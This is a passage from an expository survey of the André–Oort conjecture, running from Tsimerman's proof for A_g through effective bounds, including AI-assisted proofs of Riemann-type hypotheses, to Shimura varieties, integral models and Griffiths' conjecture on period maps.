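where $C_g$ and $c_g$ depend only on $g$. Any two members of $\mathcal{S}$ have equations over a common field whose degree is at most a bounded multiple of $d$. Since their heights are negligible, only $d$ can make this bound large, and so

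$$|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|^{1/4-o(1)}\;\leq\;C\,d^{\,c_g}.$$

The number of conjugates $d$ is therefore at least a constant times $|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|^{\delta}$, for any $\delta<1/(4c_g)$.

For example, if the discriminant of $E$ is about $10^{40}$, then $\mathcal{S}$ has at least about $10^{10}$ members, ignoring the $o(1)$ terms. If $d$ were so small that Masser and Wüstholz's bound was only $10^5$, an isogeny of degree at most $10^5$ would connect any two members, so $\mathcal{S}$ could have only about $10^5$ members.

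This covers abelian varieties whose ring of self-maps is the full ring $\mathcal{O}_E$. For the rest, Tsimerman returned to the map between class groups. Its image has the same size as the Galois orbit up to a bounded factor, so the new bound on orbits shows that the image is large. His 2011 paper had already shown that a large image implies Edixhoven's bound for every CM point of $\mathcal{A}_g$. He thus used heights to answer the question about class groups that he had been unable to answer directly for $g>6$.

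The conjecture for $\mathcal{A}_g$ then follows as it did for products of modular curves. Let $\Delta=|\mathrm{Disc}(R_x)|$ for a CM point $x$ of a subvariety $V$. In his thesis, Tsimerman had proved that the matrix representing $x$ in Siegel's fundamental domain has height at most a power of $\Delta$. Its entries are algebraic of degree at most $2g$. Peterzil and Starchenko had shown that the map from this domain to $\mathcal{A}_g$ is definable in $\mathbb{R}_{\mathrm{an,exp}}$. Together with the new lower bound on Galois orbits, the Pila–Wilkie and Ax–Lindemann theorems imply that all but finitely many CM points of $V$ lie on special subvarieties of $V$ of positive dimension. A similar argument, applied to special subvarieties instead of points, completes the proof.

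Tsimerman's 12-page paper appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2018, in the same volume as both proofs of the averaged formula, which are each more than 100 pages long. In 2021, Gal Binyamini, Harry Schmidt and Yafaev showed in *Lower bounds for Galois orbits of special points on Shimura varieties* that a counting theorem can replace the isogeny theorem in the proof. This mattered for the general conjecture, where no isogeny theorem is available.

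### Abelian varieties isogenous to no Jacobian

Tsimerman had already used CM points to answer a question about Jacobians. The Jacobian of a smooth projective curve of genus $g$ is a principally polarised abelian variety of dimension $g$, constructed from the periods of the curve. The curves of genus $g\geq2$ form a family of dimension $3g-3$, while $\mathcal{A}_g$ has dimension $g(g+1)/2$. These dimensions are equal for $g=2$ and $g=3$, but the second is larger for every $g\geq4$, so most abelian varieties of dimension 4 or more are not Jacobians. Nicholas Katz and Oort asked whether, for each $g\geq4$, there is an abelian variety of dimension $g$ over the algebraic numbers that is not even isogenous to a Jacobian.

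Over the complex numbers, it is easy to show that some abelian varieties of each dimension $g \geq 4$ are not isogenous to any Jacobian. Those that are isogenous to Jacobians lie in a countable union of lower-dimensional subvarieties of $\mathcal{A}_g$, which cannot cover the whole space. This argument doesn't work over the algebraic numbers, because $\mathcal{A}_g$ has only countably many points with algebraic coordinates, and a countable union of subvarieties could contain them all.

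Chai and Oort showed that the André–Oort conjecture implies that, for every $g\geq4$, some abelian variety of dimension $g$ over the algebraic numbers is not isogenous to a Jacobian. Suppose instead that, for some $g\geq4$, every such variety is isogenous to a Jacobian. Choose infinitely many Weyl CM fields $E$ of degree $2g$ with different totally real subfields $E_0$. Isogenies preserve the CM field, so for each $E$ some Jacobian has CM by $E$. Let $V$ be the closure of the set of Jacobians in $\mathcal{A}_g$. By André–Oort, finitely many special subvarieties of $V$ contain all these CM points, so one of them, $W$, contains infinitely many.

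Chai and Oort proved that a special subvariety of positive dimension through a Weyl CM point is either all of $\mathcal{A}_g$ or a Hilbert modular variety, which parametrises abelian varieties with an action by integers of the field $E_0$. A single Hilbert modular variety cannot contain Weyl CM points with different fields $E_0$. So $W$ would be all of $\mathcal{A}_g$, which is impossible because $V$ has smaller dimension.

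When Chai and Oort found this argument, André–Oort was known for $\mathcal{A}_g$ only under GRH. In the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2012, Tsimerman proved their result without GRH for every $g\geq4$. He constructed a special sequence of CM points for which Klingler and Yafaev's argument works without any unproved hypothesis. His 2015 theorem made Chai and Oort's original argument unconditional too.

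### GRH and computable bounds

Tsimerman's theorem, like Pila's for products of modular curves, gave no way to compute the finite list. The obstacles in both cases were the constant in the counting theorem and a possible Landau–Siegel zero. Such a zero would affect the Brauer–Siegel theorem, which the proof uses to bound both $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $L(1,\eta)$.

Computable results existed only for special families. For curves in $\mathcal{A}_1\times\mathcal{A}_1$, Lars Kühne found one, and so, independently, did Yuri Bilu, Masser and Zannier. Kühne could show, for example, that no two $j$-invariants of CM elliptic curves add up to 1. Binyamini and Masser treated non-compact curves in Hilbert modular surfaces. In September 2026, *A uniform effective André-Oort result* (2026) added the hypersurfaces

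$$a_1x_1^m+\cdots+a_nx_n^m=b$$

in $\mathcal{A}_1^n$, where the coefficients are algebraic numbers.

The general obstacle disappeared a few weeks later. As Frei and colleagues summarise it, OpenAI's quasi-Riemann hypothesis excludes zeros with real part above $7/8$ for every Dirichlet $L$-function, a series $\sum\chi(n)/n^s$ where $\chi$ is a periodic multiplicative function. Dean Cureton and Thorner then proved, in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026), that $\zeta_K(s)$ has no zero with real part above $1-1/6000$ for any number field $K$. They produced and checked their proof with the program AxiomProver. For a CM field of fixed degree, all zeros are now at least a fixed distance from 1, so the Faltings height is at most a computable constant times $\log|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|$. Binyamini had already removed the other obstacle by making the counting theorem effective.

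They also made the older approach unconditional. If no zeros of the zeta function of a Galois extension have real part above $1-\delta$, Frei and colleagues find a split prime of size at most about $(\log\Delta)^{1/\delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the absolute value of the discriminant. Even with $\delta=1/6000$, this bound is smaller than any fixed positive power of $\Delta$ once $\Delta$ is large enough. Pila notes that such bounds now provide what Klingler, Ullmo and Yafaev had assumed GRH to get.

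On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it covers the Riemann hypothesis and GRH for all Dirichlet $L$-functions. Alpöge released the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, as about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Michael Rubinstein compiled all the files and confirmed the proof with a second, independently written checker. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version rewritten with Claude that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines.

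The Riemann hypothesis alone would not have helped with André–Oort, because it concerns only $\zeta(s)$. GRH for Dirichlet $L$-functions is also weaker than what Klingler, Ullmo and Yafaev assumed. The difference is easy to miss because "GRH" has two meanings. The literature on André–Oort uses it for the Dedekind zeta functions of CM fields, whereas Cook's *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) uses it for Dirichlet $L$-functions and uses "extended Riemann hypothesis" for Dedekind zeta functions.

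The Dedekind zeta function of a number field is a product of Dirichlet $L$-functions exactly when the field is a Galois extension of $\mathbb{Q}$ with commutative Galois group. Imaginary quadratic fields have this property, as do the fields that several of them generate together. Alpöge's theorem therefore supplies the hypothesis in Edixhoven's proof for products of modular curves. It does not cover fields such as $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-3+\sqrt2})$, a CM field of degree 4 that is not Galois over $\mathbb{Q}$. Such fields are typical for CM points of $\mathcal{A}_2$.

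Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* closed this gap nine days later. It covers every CM field $E$, the case that Klingler, Ullmo and Yafaev had assumed, because $\zeta_E(s)=\zeta_{E_0}(s)\,L(s,\eta)$ and Alpöge's method extends to both factors. The proof relies on three published results, including the averaged Colmez formula, which Tsimerman had used to avoid GRH in 2015.

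The November proofs improve the numerical bounds but give no new cases of André–Oort, and computable bounds had already become possible in October. For two elliptic curves with CM by the same field, Edixhoven's argument needs a split prime below about $\Delta^{1/4}$. OpenAI's October theorem gives a prime of size about $(\log\Delta)^8$. If one ignores constants and smaller factors, this is below $\Delta^{1/4}$ only when $\Delta$ exceeds about $10^{71}$. With the exponent 2 from GRH, $\Delta$ need only exceed about $2\times10^{11}$.

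### The full Colmez conjecture

The averaged formula determines the individual heights when all the CM types of $E$ are Galois conjugate. Conjugate types have the same Faltings height, so each height then equals the average. This happens for every Weyl CM field and for $\mathbb{Q}(e^{2\pi i/5})$, which has four types.

For other fields, the average gives less information. The eight CM types of the field $\mathbb{Q}(e^{2\pi i/7})$ form two conjugacy classes, one with six types and one with two. If the types in these classes have heights $h_1$ and $h_2$ respectively, the averaged formula gives only the value of $6h_1+2h_2$. Colmez's formula is known for this field because Colmez and Andrew Obus proved it for all CM fields with commutative Galois group over $\mathbb{Q}$.

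The Colmez conjecture remains open in general, as Pila noted in November 2026. *Towards the Colmez Conjecture* (2025) reduces it to a formula for periods on surfaces. The reduction assigns a height to each partial CM type, which contains an embedding from only some of the complex-conjugate pairs.

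## The André–Oort conjecture for all Shimura varieties

After Tsimerman proved the conjecture for $\mathcal{A}_g$, the counting method still needed only a lower bound on the size of the Galois orbits of special points to work for an arbitrary Shimura variety $S$. Klingler, Ullmo and Yafaev had already proved definability and Ax–Lindemann for every $S$, and Christopher Daw and Martin Orr had bounded the heights of the preimages of special points. In April 2021, Binyamini, Schmidt and Yafaev showed in *Lower bounds for Galois orbits of special points on Shimura varieties* that the missing bound follows from an upper bound on the heights of the special points themselves. Pila, Shankar and Tsimerman proved that upper bound in September 2021 in *Canonical Heights on Shimura Varieties and the André-Oort conjecture*.

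### Shimura varieties without abelian varieties

A Shimura variety is of abelian type if, roughly speaking, finite maps relate it to a special subvariety of some $\mathcal{A}_g$. Tsimerman's 2015 bound implies André–Oort for all of these. The Shimura varieties not of abelian type come from the exceptional Lie groups $E_6$ and $E_7$ and from certain mixtures of orthogonal groups. The smallest examples for $E_6$ and $E_7$ have dimensions 16 and 27. Their points represent Hodge structures, but, as Pila notes, nobody knows whether those structures come from any algebraic varieties.

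Tsimerman's proof for $\mathcal{A}_g$ relied on the Faltings height and the Masser–Wüstholz isogeny theorem, both of which require abelian varieties. Binyamini, Schmidt and Yafaev knew of no analogue of the isogeny theorem, proven or conjectural, for general Shimura varieties.

Special points still make sense. Let $G$ be the algebraic group behind $S$. Each point of the symmetric domain corresponds to a homomorphism from $\mathbb{C}^\times$ to the real points of $G$, and the point is special if some algebraic torus $T\subset G$ over $\mathbb{Q}$ contains the image. Take the smallest such $T$, and let $L$ be the smallest field over which $T$ becomes a product of copies of the multiplicative group. The discriminant of the special point is

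$$\Delta=[K_T^m:K_T]\cdot|\mathrm{Disc}\,L|,$$

where $K_T^m$ is the maximal compact open subgroup of the finite-adelic points of $T$, and $K_T$ is the part of it that the level structure of $S$ allows. For CM abelian varieties, the index reflects how much smaller the ring of self-maps is than the full ring of integers.

### Large Galois orbits from point counting

So far, the counting method has needed lower bounds on the size of Galois orbits as an input. Harry Schmidt noticed that one can use a sharper counting theorem to prove these bounds, and he first did this for tori and elliptic curves.

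Roots of unity show how it works. Let $f$ be the degree of a primitive $N$-th root of unity, and pretend that we do not know it. All $\varphi(N)$ primitive $N$-th roots have the same degree, since each is a power of any other. They give $\varphi(N)$ points $(a/N,\,e(a/N))$ on the graph of $e(s)=\exp(2\pi i s)$ over $0\leq s<1$. The logarithmic height (the logarithm of the height) of $a/N$ is at most $\log N$, and that of a root of unity is 0. Suppose we have a theorem that the graph contains at most $C(f+h)^\kappa$ points of degree at most $f$ and logarithmic height at most $h$. Then

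$$\varphi(N)\leq C(f+\log N)^\kappa,$$

so $f$ is at least a constant times $N^{1/\kappa-\varepsilon}$. The true value is $f=\varphi(N)$, so this bound is weak but sufficient.

The Pila–Wilkie theorem cannot be used here, because its bound is $Ce^{\varepsilon h}$ with $h=\log T$, which is exponential in $h$, and the constant depends on the degree in an unspecified way. Binyamini's *Point counting for foliations over number fields* (2020) proves a bound that is polynomial in both $f$ and $h$ for sets that arise from suitable algebraic differential equations. The graph of the quotient map $u:\Omega\to S$ is such a set, and it contains no algebraic curves, so there is no algebraic part to leave out. The theorem covers only compact regions, but a fundamental domain can be unbounded, so Binyamini, Schmidt and Yafaev had to control how the constants grow near the boundary of $S$. They could do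 so because the differential equations have only regular singularities there.

Now let $x$ be a special point of discriminant $\Delta$. Its torus $T$ defines a finite set $\Sigma$ of special points that includes $x$. It plays the same role as the set of abelian varieties with a given CM field and type in Tsimerman's proof. Three facts about $\Sigma$ are available without abelian varieties:

- It has at least a constant times $\Delta^c$ points, where $c>0$ depends only on $S$.
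- All its points have the same discriminant and the same degree $f$.
- Their preimages in the fundamental domain have logarithmic height at most a constant times $\log\Delta$, up to an additive constant, by the theorem of Daw and Orr.

If the points of $\Sigma$ themselves have logarithmic height at most $\Delta^{o(1)}$, the counting theorem gives

$$\Delta^c\;\leq\;C\bigl(f+\Delta^{o(1)}\bigr)^\kappa,$$

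and $f$ must be at least a fixed positive power of $\Delta$. For example, ignore the constants and suppose that $c=\tfrac14$, $\kappa=4$ and $\Delta=10^{40}$. Then $\Sigma$ has $10^{10}$ points, so $f+h$ is at least $10^{2.5}\approx316$. If $h$ is only 10, each point has more than 300 conjugates.

The height bound was already known for Shimura varieties of abelian type, so the paper gave a new proof of André–Oort for them. The paper stated the height bound as a conjecture for all other Shimura varieties.

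### Why the height has to be canonical

A line bundle attaches a one-dimensional vector space, its fibre, to each point of a variety. To define a height, one chooses a norm on the fibres for every place $v$ of a number field $F$, that is, for every prime and for every real or complex embedding. If $s$ is a section of the bundle that does not vanish at $P$, then

$$h(P)=-\sum_v\frac{[F_v:\mathbb{Q}_v]}{[F:\mathbb{Q}]}\log|s(P)|_v .$$

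The choice of $s$ does not matter, because the contributions of any non-zero number to the sum cancel by the product formula.

For a rational number $a/b$, viewed as a point of the projective line, one can take $s$ to be the first coordinate, with norm $|a|_v/\max(|a|_v,|b|_v)$. At $3/4$, the real place contributes $\log\tfrac43$, the prime 3 contributes $\log3$, and all other primes contribute 0. The total is $\log4$, the logarithm of the height of $3/4$ as defined earlier.

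Any two reasonable choices of norms on the same bundle give heights that differ by a bounded amount, so the choice normally does not matter. It matters here because the proof compares each special point of $S$ with points of other Shimura varieties, and the comparison is different for each special point. Bounding the error in each comparison separately is not enough, because the bound could change from one special point to the next. The norms must therefore be canonical enough for maps between Shimura varieties to respect them, up to an error controlled in terms of $\Delta$.

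One may assume that $G$ is simple and has trivial centre. Pila and colleagues then use the adjoint representation, in which $G$ acts on its own Lie algebra. This representation gives a family of Hodge structures over $S$, and the smallest non-zero pieces of their filtrations form a vector bundle. The determinant of this bundle is the line bundle used to define the height. Its norm at the real and complex places comes from a polarisation of the Hodge structures, whereas the norm for the Faltings height comes from the integral of $\omega\wedge\overline\omega$.

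### The norms at each prime

For an abelian variety, equations with integral coefficients determine the norm at a prime $p$. An exceptional Shimura variety has no such equations for the objects its points represent, but the representation of $G$ also gives a lattice $\mathbb{Z}_p^r$ at each algebraic point, with an action of the Galois group. By $p$-adic Hodge theory, this action determines the graded pieces of the Hodge filtration at that point. The lattice therefore induces a norm on these pieces, which Pila and colleagues call the intrinsic norm. They use work of Peter Scholze and of Ruochuan Liu and Xinwen Zhu to show that the norm behaves well as the point varies. The intrinsic norm exists at every prime, and maps between Shimura varieties preserve it.

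The difficulty is to combine infinitely many primes. At all but finitely many of them, the norms should come from a single integral model of the bundle, since otherwise infinitely many small discrepancies could add up to an infinite one. Pila and colleagues suspect that the intrinsic norms have this property but could not prove it. At large primes they use another norm. If the Galois action is crystalline, which is the $p$-adic counterpart of good reduction, a theory of Jean-Marc Fontaine and Guy Laffaille gives a lattice in the bundle itself, and so a "crystalline norm". For a local system of rank $r$ with Hodge weights between 0 and $a$, the two norms agree up to a factor of

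$$p^{\,a(r-1)/(p-1)}$$

when $p$ is large enough. This factor tends to 1 as $p$ grows, but the sum of $\log p/(p-1)$ over all primes diverges, so the estimate does not allow one to use the intrinsic norm everywhere. The height in the proof uses crystalline norms at almost all primes and intrinsic norms at the rest. Pila calls it "almost canonical".

This requires the $p$-adic local systems on $S$ to be crystalline for almost every $p$. Hélène Esnault and Michael Groechenig had proved such a statement for rigid local systems on compact varieties, and their appendix to the paper extends it to the non-compact case needed here. A local system is a representation of the fundamental group, and it is rigid if its only small deformations are equivalent representations. Rigidity fails on the complex plane without 0 and 1, because its fundamental group is free on two generators and the matrices representing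 them can be varied freely. On an exceptional Shimura variety, a theorem of Grigory Margulis excludes deformations. The theorem applies when $G$ has real rank at least 2, and the rank is 2 for the relevant forms of $E_6$ and 3 for that of $E_7$. Pila and colleagues call it "good fortune" that every irreducible Shimura variety that is not of abelian type has rank at least 2. Modular curves have rank 1, but they are of abelian type.

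The remaining step is to match the crystalline lattices with an integral model of the bundle. Both carry a flat connection, so they agree everywhere if they agree at one point. Pila and colleagues check this at a special point, where the Hodge structure can be built from those of CM abelian varieties by tensor products and similar operations, even though no family of abelian varieties exists over $S$ as a whole.

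### Bounding the height with partial CM types

All points of $\Sigma$ have the same height if the norms on $\Sigma$ are defined in terms of $T$ alone. Given two points, some adelic element $t$ of $T$ moves one to the other. It changes the lattices at only finitely many primes, and the difference of the two heights is a sum of rational multiples of $\log p$ for these primes. For any given prime, one can choose $t$ so that the lattices do not change at that prime. Since the logarithms of the primes are linearly independent over $\mathbb{Q}$, every coefficient must be zero.

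The torus $T$ acts on the Lie algebra of $G$ through characters called roots. The Galois conjugates of a root correspond to embeddings of a CM field $E$, and the Hodge structure assigns each embedding the value $1$, $0$ or $-1$. The embeddings with value $1$ form a partial CM type $\Phi$. Their complex conjugates have value $-1$, so $\Phi$ contains at most one embedding from each conjugate pair. The height of the special point is a combination of a bounded number of heights $h(E,\Phi)$, up to an error of at most a constant times $\log\Delta$. If $\Phi$ is a full CM type, $h(E,\Phi)$ is essentially a Faltings height, and it is at most $|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|^{o(1)}$ by the averaged Colmez formula.

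For the other partial types, Pila and colleagues use a construction of Deligne that combines partial types into full ones. Take $F=\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt5)$ and the three CM fields

$$E_0=F(\sqrt{-1}),\qquad E_1=F(\sqrt{-3}),\qquad E_2=F(\sqrt{-7}).$$

Each has four complex embeddings, in two conjugate pairs, one pair above each embedding of $F$. Let $h_i$ be the height for a partial type of $E_i$ with just one embedding. Since $E_i$ is Galois over $\mathbb{Q}$, it does not matter which embedding we take. Choose one embedding of $E_0$ and one of $E_1$, above different embeddings of $F$. Each extends in two ways to the field $E_0E_1$, which has eight embeddings, and the four extensions form a full CM type. Its height is $2(h_0+h_1)$, so the Colmez formula controls $h_0+h_1$. The same holds for the other two pairs of fields, and

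$$h_0=\tfrac12\bigl[(h_0+h_1)+(h_0+h_2)-(h_1+h_2)\bigr].$$

Bost's lower bound for Faltings heights ensures that the subtracted term is not very negative, so $h_0$ is small too.

In general $E_0$ varies and $F$ has degree $d$. One then needs $d$ auxiliary fields whose discriminants are at most a power of the discriminant of $E_0$. The Colmez formula controls the sum of any $d$ of the $d+1$ heights. A partial type with several embeddings becomes full when one adds single embeddings from auxiliary fields, and the heights for those single embeddings are already controlled. If $E$ is not Galois, one first passes to its Galois closure.

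Special points on every Shimura variety therefore have height at most $\Delta^{o(1)}$, and by the theorem of Binyamini, Schmidt and Yafaev their Galois orbits are large. The counting method then shows, as for $\mathcal{A}_g$, that every subvariety of a Shimura variety contains only finitely many maximal special subvarieties, and no step of the proof assumes GRH.

The paper of Binyamini, Schmidt and Yafaev appeared in *Mathematische Annalen* in 2023. The proof of the height bound had not appeared in a journal by late 2026. Simpson still listed it as a preprint in October, as did Pila, one of its co-authors, in November.

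### Mixed Shimura varieties

The proof also settles the conjecture for mixed Shimura varieties. One example is the universal family of abelian varieties over $\mathcal{A}_g$ (with some level structure), whose points are pairs $(A, x)$ of an abelian variety $A$ and a point $x$ of $A$. Such a pair is special if $A$ has CM and $x$ is torsion, so the mixed conjecture combines André–Oort with statements of Manin–Mumford type.

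In the Legendre family $y^2=x(x-1)(x-t)$, the points with $x=2$ form a curve. These points are not all torsion, so the curve is not special and contains only finitely many special points. One is the point $(2,0)$ at $t=2$. It has order 2, and its elliptic curve is isomorphic to $y^2=x^3-x$, which has CM.

Gao had proved Ax–Lindemann for mixed Shimura varieties and shown, in *Towards the André-Oort conjecture for mixed Shimura varieties*, that a suitable lower bound on Galois orbits for the pure part (here $\mathcal{A}_g$) implies one for the whole variety. So when the bound was proved for all pure Shimura varieties in 2021, the conjecture followed for all mixed ones.

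### Integral models of exceptional Shimura varieties

To define heights, Pila and colleagues needed a model of $S$ that one can reduce modulo all but finitely many primes. They showed that no special point reduces to the boundary of this model. Robert Langlands had asked for more, a distinguished smooth model at each suitable prime, and James Milne made the question precise. For $\mathcal{A}_g$, abelian varieties over finite fields provide such a model. In *Integral canonical models of exceptional Shimura varieties* (2024), Bakker, Shankar and Tsimerman proved that every Shimura variety has one at all but finitely many primes of its field of definition.

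An extension property distinguishes the model. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be a smooth model of a compact Shimura variety $S$ over the $p$-adic integers. It has the extension property if, for every smooth scheme $\mathcal{T}$ over the $p$-adic integers, every map to $S$ from the part of $\mathcal{T}$ in characteristic 0 extends to a map $\mathcal{T}\to\mathcal{S}$. Two models with this property coincide, since the identity map of $S$ extends in both directions. If $S$ is not compact, the property concerns only maps for which the pullback of a certain $\ell$-adic local system extends to $\mathcal{T}$, for some $\ell\neq p$. This condition keeps the reduction of $\mathcal{T}$ from mapping into the boundary.

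The projective line over $\mathbb{Z}_p$ lacks the extension property. For example, the map $x\mapsto(x:p)$ from the affine line $\mathcal{T}$ with coordinate $x$ is defined everywhere in characteristic 0, but modulo $p$ it is undefined at $x=0$, where both coordinates vanish. Blowing up this point replaces it with a curve, but the map then sends that curve onto the whole projective line modulo $p$.

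In the main step of their proof, Bakker and colleagues show that this cannot happen for a Shimura variety when $p$ is large. Suppose $\mathcal{T}$ is a family of curves over the $p$-adic integers, and the map to $\mathcal{S}$ is defined after blowing up some points. The model $\mathcal{S}$ carries a Fontaine–Laffaille module, the $p$-adic counterpart of a family of Hodge structures. Theorems of Hokaj and of Guo and Yang show that the module's pullback extends over $\mathcal{T}$, so it is constant along each curve introduced by the blowup. The Griffiths bundle, an ample line bundle formed from the module, therefore becomes trivial on these curves. Because the bundle is ample, each of these curves must map to a single point, so the map is defined on $\mathcal{T}$ itself. The higher-dimensional case follows by induction, using hyperplane sections.

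Several results known for abelian varieties over finite fields now have analogues for exceptional Shimura varieties. At every point of $\mathcal{S}$ over a finite field, Frobenius acts semisimply on the $\ell$-adic local system, meaning that its matrix is diagonalisable over a larger field. Most points modulo $p$ are "$\mu$-ordinary", and each of these lifts canonically to a special point in characteristic 0. If two ordinary points have isomorphic $\ell$-adic Galois representations, their canonical lifts have isomorphic rational Hodge structures. This corresponds to John Tate's theorem that the Galois representation determines an abelian variety over a finite field up to isogeny.

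The proof starts from equations over a number field and discards every prime at which they behave badly, so it gives no explicit list of exceptions. Mark Kisin had proved a much stronger result for Shimura varieties of abelian type, constructing models at every odd prime where the level structure is hyperspecial, the condition Langlands had suggested. The paper on exceptional varieties is also a preprint, and its February 2025 revision uses Hokaj's theorem to correct an error in the original.

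Madapusi and Youcis (2026), in *On canonicity for integral models of Shimura varieties with hyperspecial level*, characterise the models by $p$-adic instead of $\ell$-adic data. They also show that the slopes of Frobenius at points modulo $p$ take every pattern the theory allows, not only the $\mu$-ordinary one. Their construction may work for somewhat smaller primes, but for exceptional varieties it again works only from some unspecified prime onward.

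It thus remains open whether exceptional Shimura varieties have canonical models at all hyperspecial primes. Pila and colleagues asked in 2021 whether every Shimura variety has a model over all primes in which every special point is integral. They expect so, but this question is also open. In *Compatibility of canonical ℓ-adic local systems on Shimura varieties*, Klevdal and Patrikis (2023) name the Langlands–Rapoport conjecture as a natural next target. The conjecture describes the points of the model modulo $p$, with their Frobenius action, purely in terms of the group $G$. Kisin proved a version for abelian type, where he could use isogenies between abelian varieties.

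## Griffiths' conjecture on the images of period maps

*o-minimal GAGA and a conjecture of Griffiths* (Bakker, Brunebarbe and Tsimerman, 2018) proved Phillip Griffiths' 1970 conjecture that the image of a period map is algebraic, even though the space that contains it usually is not. The proof starts from the definability of period maps in $\mathbb{R}_{\mathrm{an,exp}}$, which *Tame topology of arithmetic quotients and algebraicity of Hodge loci* (Bakker, Klingler and Tsimerman, 2018) had established a month earlier.

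### Hodge structures and period domains

Let $E_t$ be a curve in the Legendre family $y^2=x(x-1)(x-t)$. Its cohomology $H^1(E_t,\mathbb{C})$ consists of the complex-valued linear functions on its loops. There are two independent loops, so each function is given by a pair of complex numbers, and the pairs of integers form a lattice. Integrating $dx/y$ over the two loops gives the pair $(\omega_1,\omega_2)$, whose complex multiples form a line $H^{1,0}$. The complex conjugate of this line is $H^{0,1}$. Because $\tau=\omega_2/\omega_1$ is not real, the two lines are different and together span the whole space. As $t$ varies, the lattice stays fixed and the line $H^{1,0}$ moves, and $\tau$ gives its position.

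Every smooth projective variety $X$ has such data in each degree $k$, namely a lattice $H^k(X,\mathbb{Z})$ (ignoring elements of finite order) and a decomposition

$$H^k(X,\mathbb{C})=\bigoplus_{p+q=k}H^{p,q},\qquad \overline{H^{p,q}}=H^{q,p}.$$

The classes in $H^{p,q}$ come from differential forms with $p$ factors $dz_i$ and $q$ factors $d\bar z_j$. A lattice with a decomposition of this kind is a Hodge structure of weight $k$. A polarisation is a bilinear form $Q$ that takes whole-number values on the lattice and satisfies certain sign conditions on the $H^{p,q}$. For $E_t$ one can take $Q(u,v)=u_1v_2-u_2v_1$. The sign condition is then $i\,Q(v,\bar v)>0$ for $v=(1,\tau)$. The left-hand side equals $2\operatorname{Im}\tau$, so the condition means that $\tau$ lies in the upper half-plane.

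The spaces $H^{p,q}$ do not all vary holomorphically with $X$. The line $H^{0,1}$ above, for example, depends on $\bar\tau$. But, as Simpson explains, the sums

$$F^p=\bigoplus_{r\geq p}H^{r,k-r}$$

do vary holomorphically, and they determine the $H^{p,q}$. The nested subspaces $F^p$ with given dimensions and the right algebraic relation to $Q$ form a projective variety $\check D$. Those that also satisfy the sign conditions form an open subset $D$, the period domain. For elliptic curves $\check D$ is the projective line and $D$ is $\mathbb{H}$. For principally polarised abelian varieties, $D=\mathbb{H}_g$.

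For other varieties, the dimension of $D$ is usually much larger than that of the family. For example, quintic threefolds, the hypersurfaces of degree 5 in four-dimensional projective space, form a family of dimension 101 up to isomorphism. Their cohomology in degree 3 has dimension 204, and the four pieces $H^{3,0},\dots,H^{0,3}$ have dimensions 1, 101, 101 and 1. The line $F^3$ in $\mathbb{C}^{204}$ depends on 203 parameters. The space $F^2$ has dimension 102, contains $F^3$, and must satisfy $Q=0$, so choosing it adds 5,151 parameters. Therefore $D$ has dimension 5,354.

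Griffiths also found that families of varieties can move only in certain directions in $D$, because the derivative of $F^p$ always lies in $F^{p-1}$, a condition called transversality. Transversality allows $F^3$ to turn in only 101 of its 203 directions for quintic threefolds, but places no restriction on abelian varieties. Simpson concludes that in general most points of $D$ are unrelated to algebraic geometry.

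### The quotient and the conjecture

Let $S$ be the base of a family of smooth projective varieties. Following the lattice around a loop in $S$ gives an integer matrix that preserves $Q$, and these matrices form the monodromy group. In the Legendre family, the map $\tau\mapsto\tau+2$ for a loop around 0 and the map $\tau\mapsto\tau/(1-2\tau)$ for a loop around 1 generate all the others. Let $\Gamma$ be an arithmetic group of integer matrices that contains the monodromy group. The period map is then a single-valued map

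$$\varphi:S\to\Gamma\backslash D.$$

The quotient $\Gamma\backslash D$ is a complex analytic space, and it is algebraic when $D$ is one of the symmetric domains used to define Shimura varieties. Griffiths, Colleen Robles and Domingo Toledo proved in 2014 that for a large class of other domains, including the one for quintic threefolds, the quotient has no algebraic structure.

Griffiths conjectured that if $\varphi$ is proper, then $\varphi(S)$ is quasi-projective. Proper means that the preimage of every compact set is compact, and a quasi-projective variety is an open part of a projective variety. For quintic threefolds, $\varphi(S)$ would be an algebraic variety of dimension 101 inside a non-algebraic space of dimension 5,354.

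Griffiths proved the case in which the image is compact. Andrew Sommese proved the case in which the image has only isolated singularities, and also showed that every image has a quasi-projective desingularisation. Mark Green, Griffiths, Radu Laza and Robles tried to prove the general case by first compactifying the image, but Bakker and colleagues noted a gap in the step that glues the boundary pieces to the interior.

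### Why period maps are definable

The definability theorem, which appeared in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* in 2020, needs a definable structure on $\Gamma\backslash D$. A space is a definable manifold if finitely many definable charts cover it and the changes of coordinates are definable. The charts here come from Siegel sets, which generalise the regions

$$|\operatorname{Re}\tau|\leq C,\qquad \operatorname{Im}\tau\geq\eta$$

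in the upper half-plane, for positive $C$ and $\eta$. Finitely many Siegel sets cover $\Gamma\backslash D$. Given two of them, only finitely many elements of $\Gamma$ move the first so that it meets the second. The gluing therefore involves finitely many integer matrices, and $\Gamma\backslash D$ becomes a semialgebraic manifold.

For $\mathcal{A}_1$ this structure differs slightly from the one given by the coordinate $j$. The Siegel set reaches infinity along a segment of values of $\operatorname{Re}\tau$, and $\Gamma$ joins the ends of this segment to form a circle, whereas the projective line has a single point at infinity. Converting between the two descriptions uses $q=e^{2\pi i\tau}$, whose absolute value is $e^{-2\pi\operatorname{Im}\tau}$, so the o-minimal structure has to include the real exponential.

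We can place $S$ inside a smooth compact variety $\bar S$ so that the points missing from $S$ form a union of smooth hypersurfaces that cross transversally. On a compact piece of $S$, the period map is a restricted analytic function, so there is nothing to prove. The difficulty is near the missing points, where $S$ looks like a product of discs, some of them punctured.

In the Legendre family near $t=0$, write $t=e^{2\pi iz}$, so that a loop around 0 replaces $z$ by $z+1$. Then

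$$\tau=2z+\frac{i\ln16}{\pi}+\text{an error of about }\frac{|t|}{2\pi}.$$

At $t=0.01$ the first two terms give $2.3484\,i$, and the true value is $2.3468\,i$. Wilfried Schmid's nilpotent orbit theorem of 1973 generalises this. After one passes to a finite cover, the monodromy around a missing point is $\exp(N)$ for a nilpotent matrix $N$, and the lifted period map has the form

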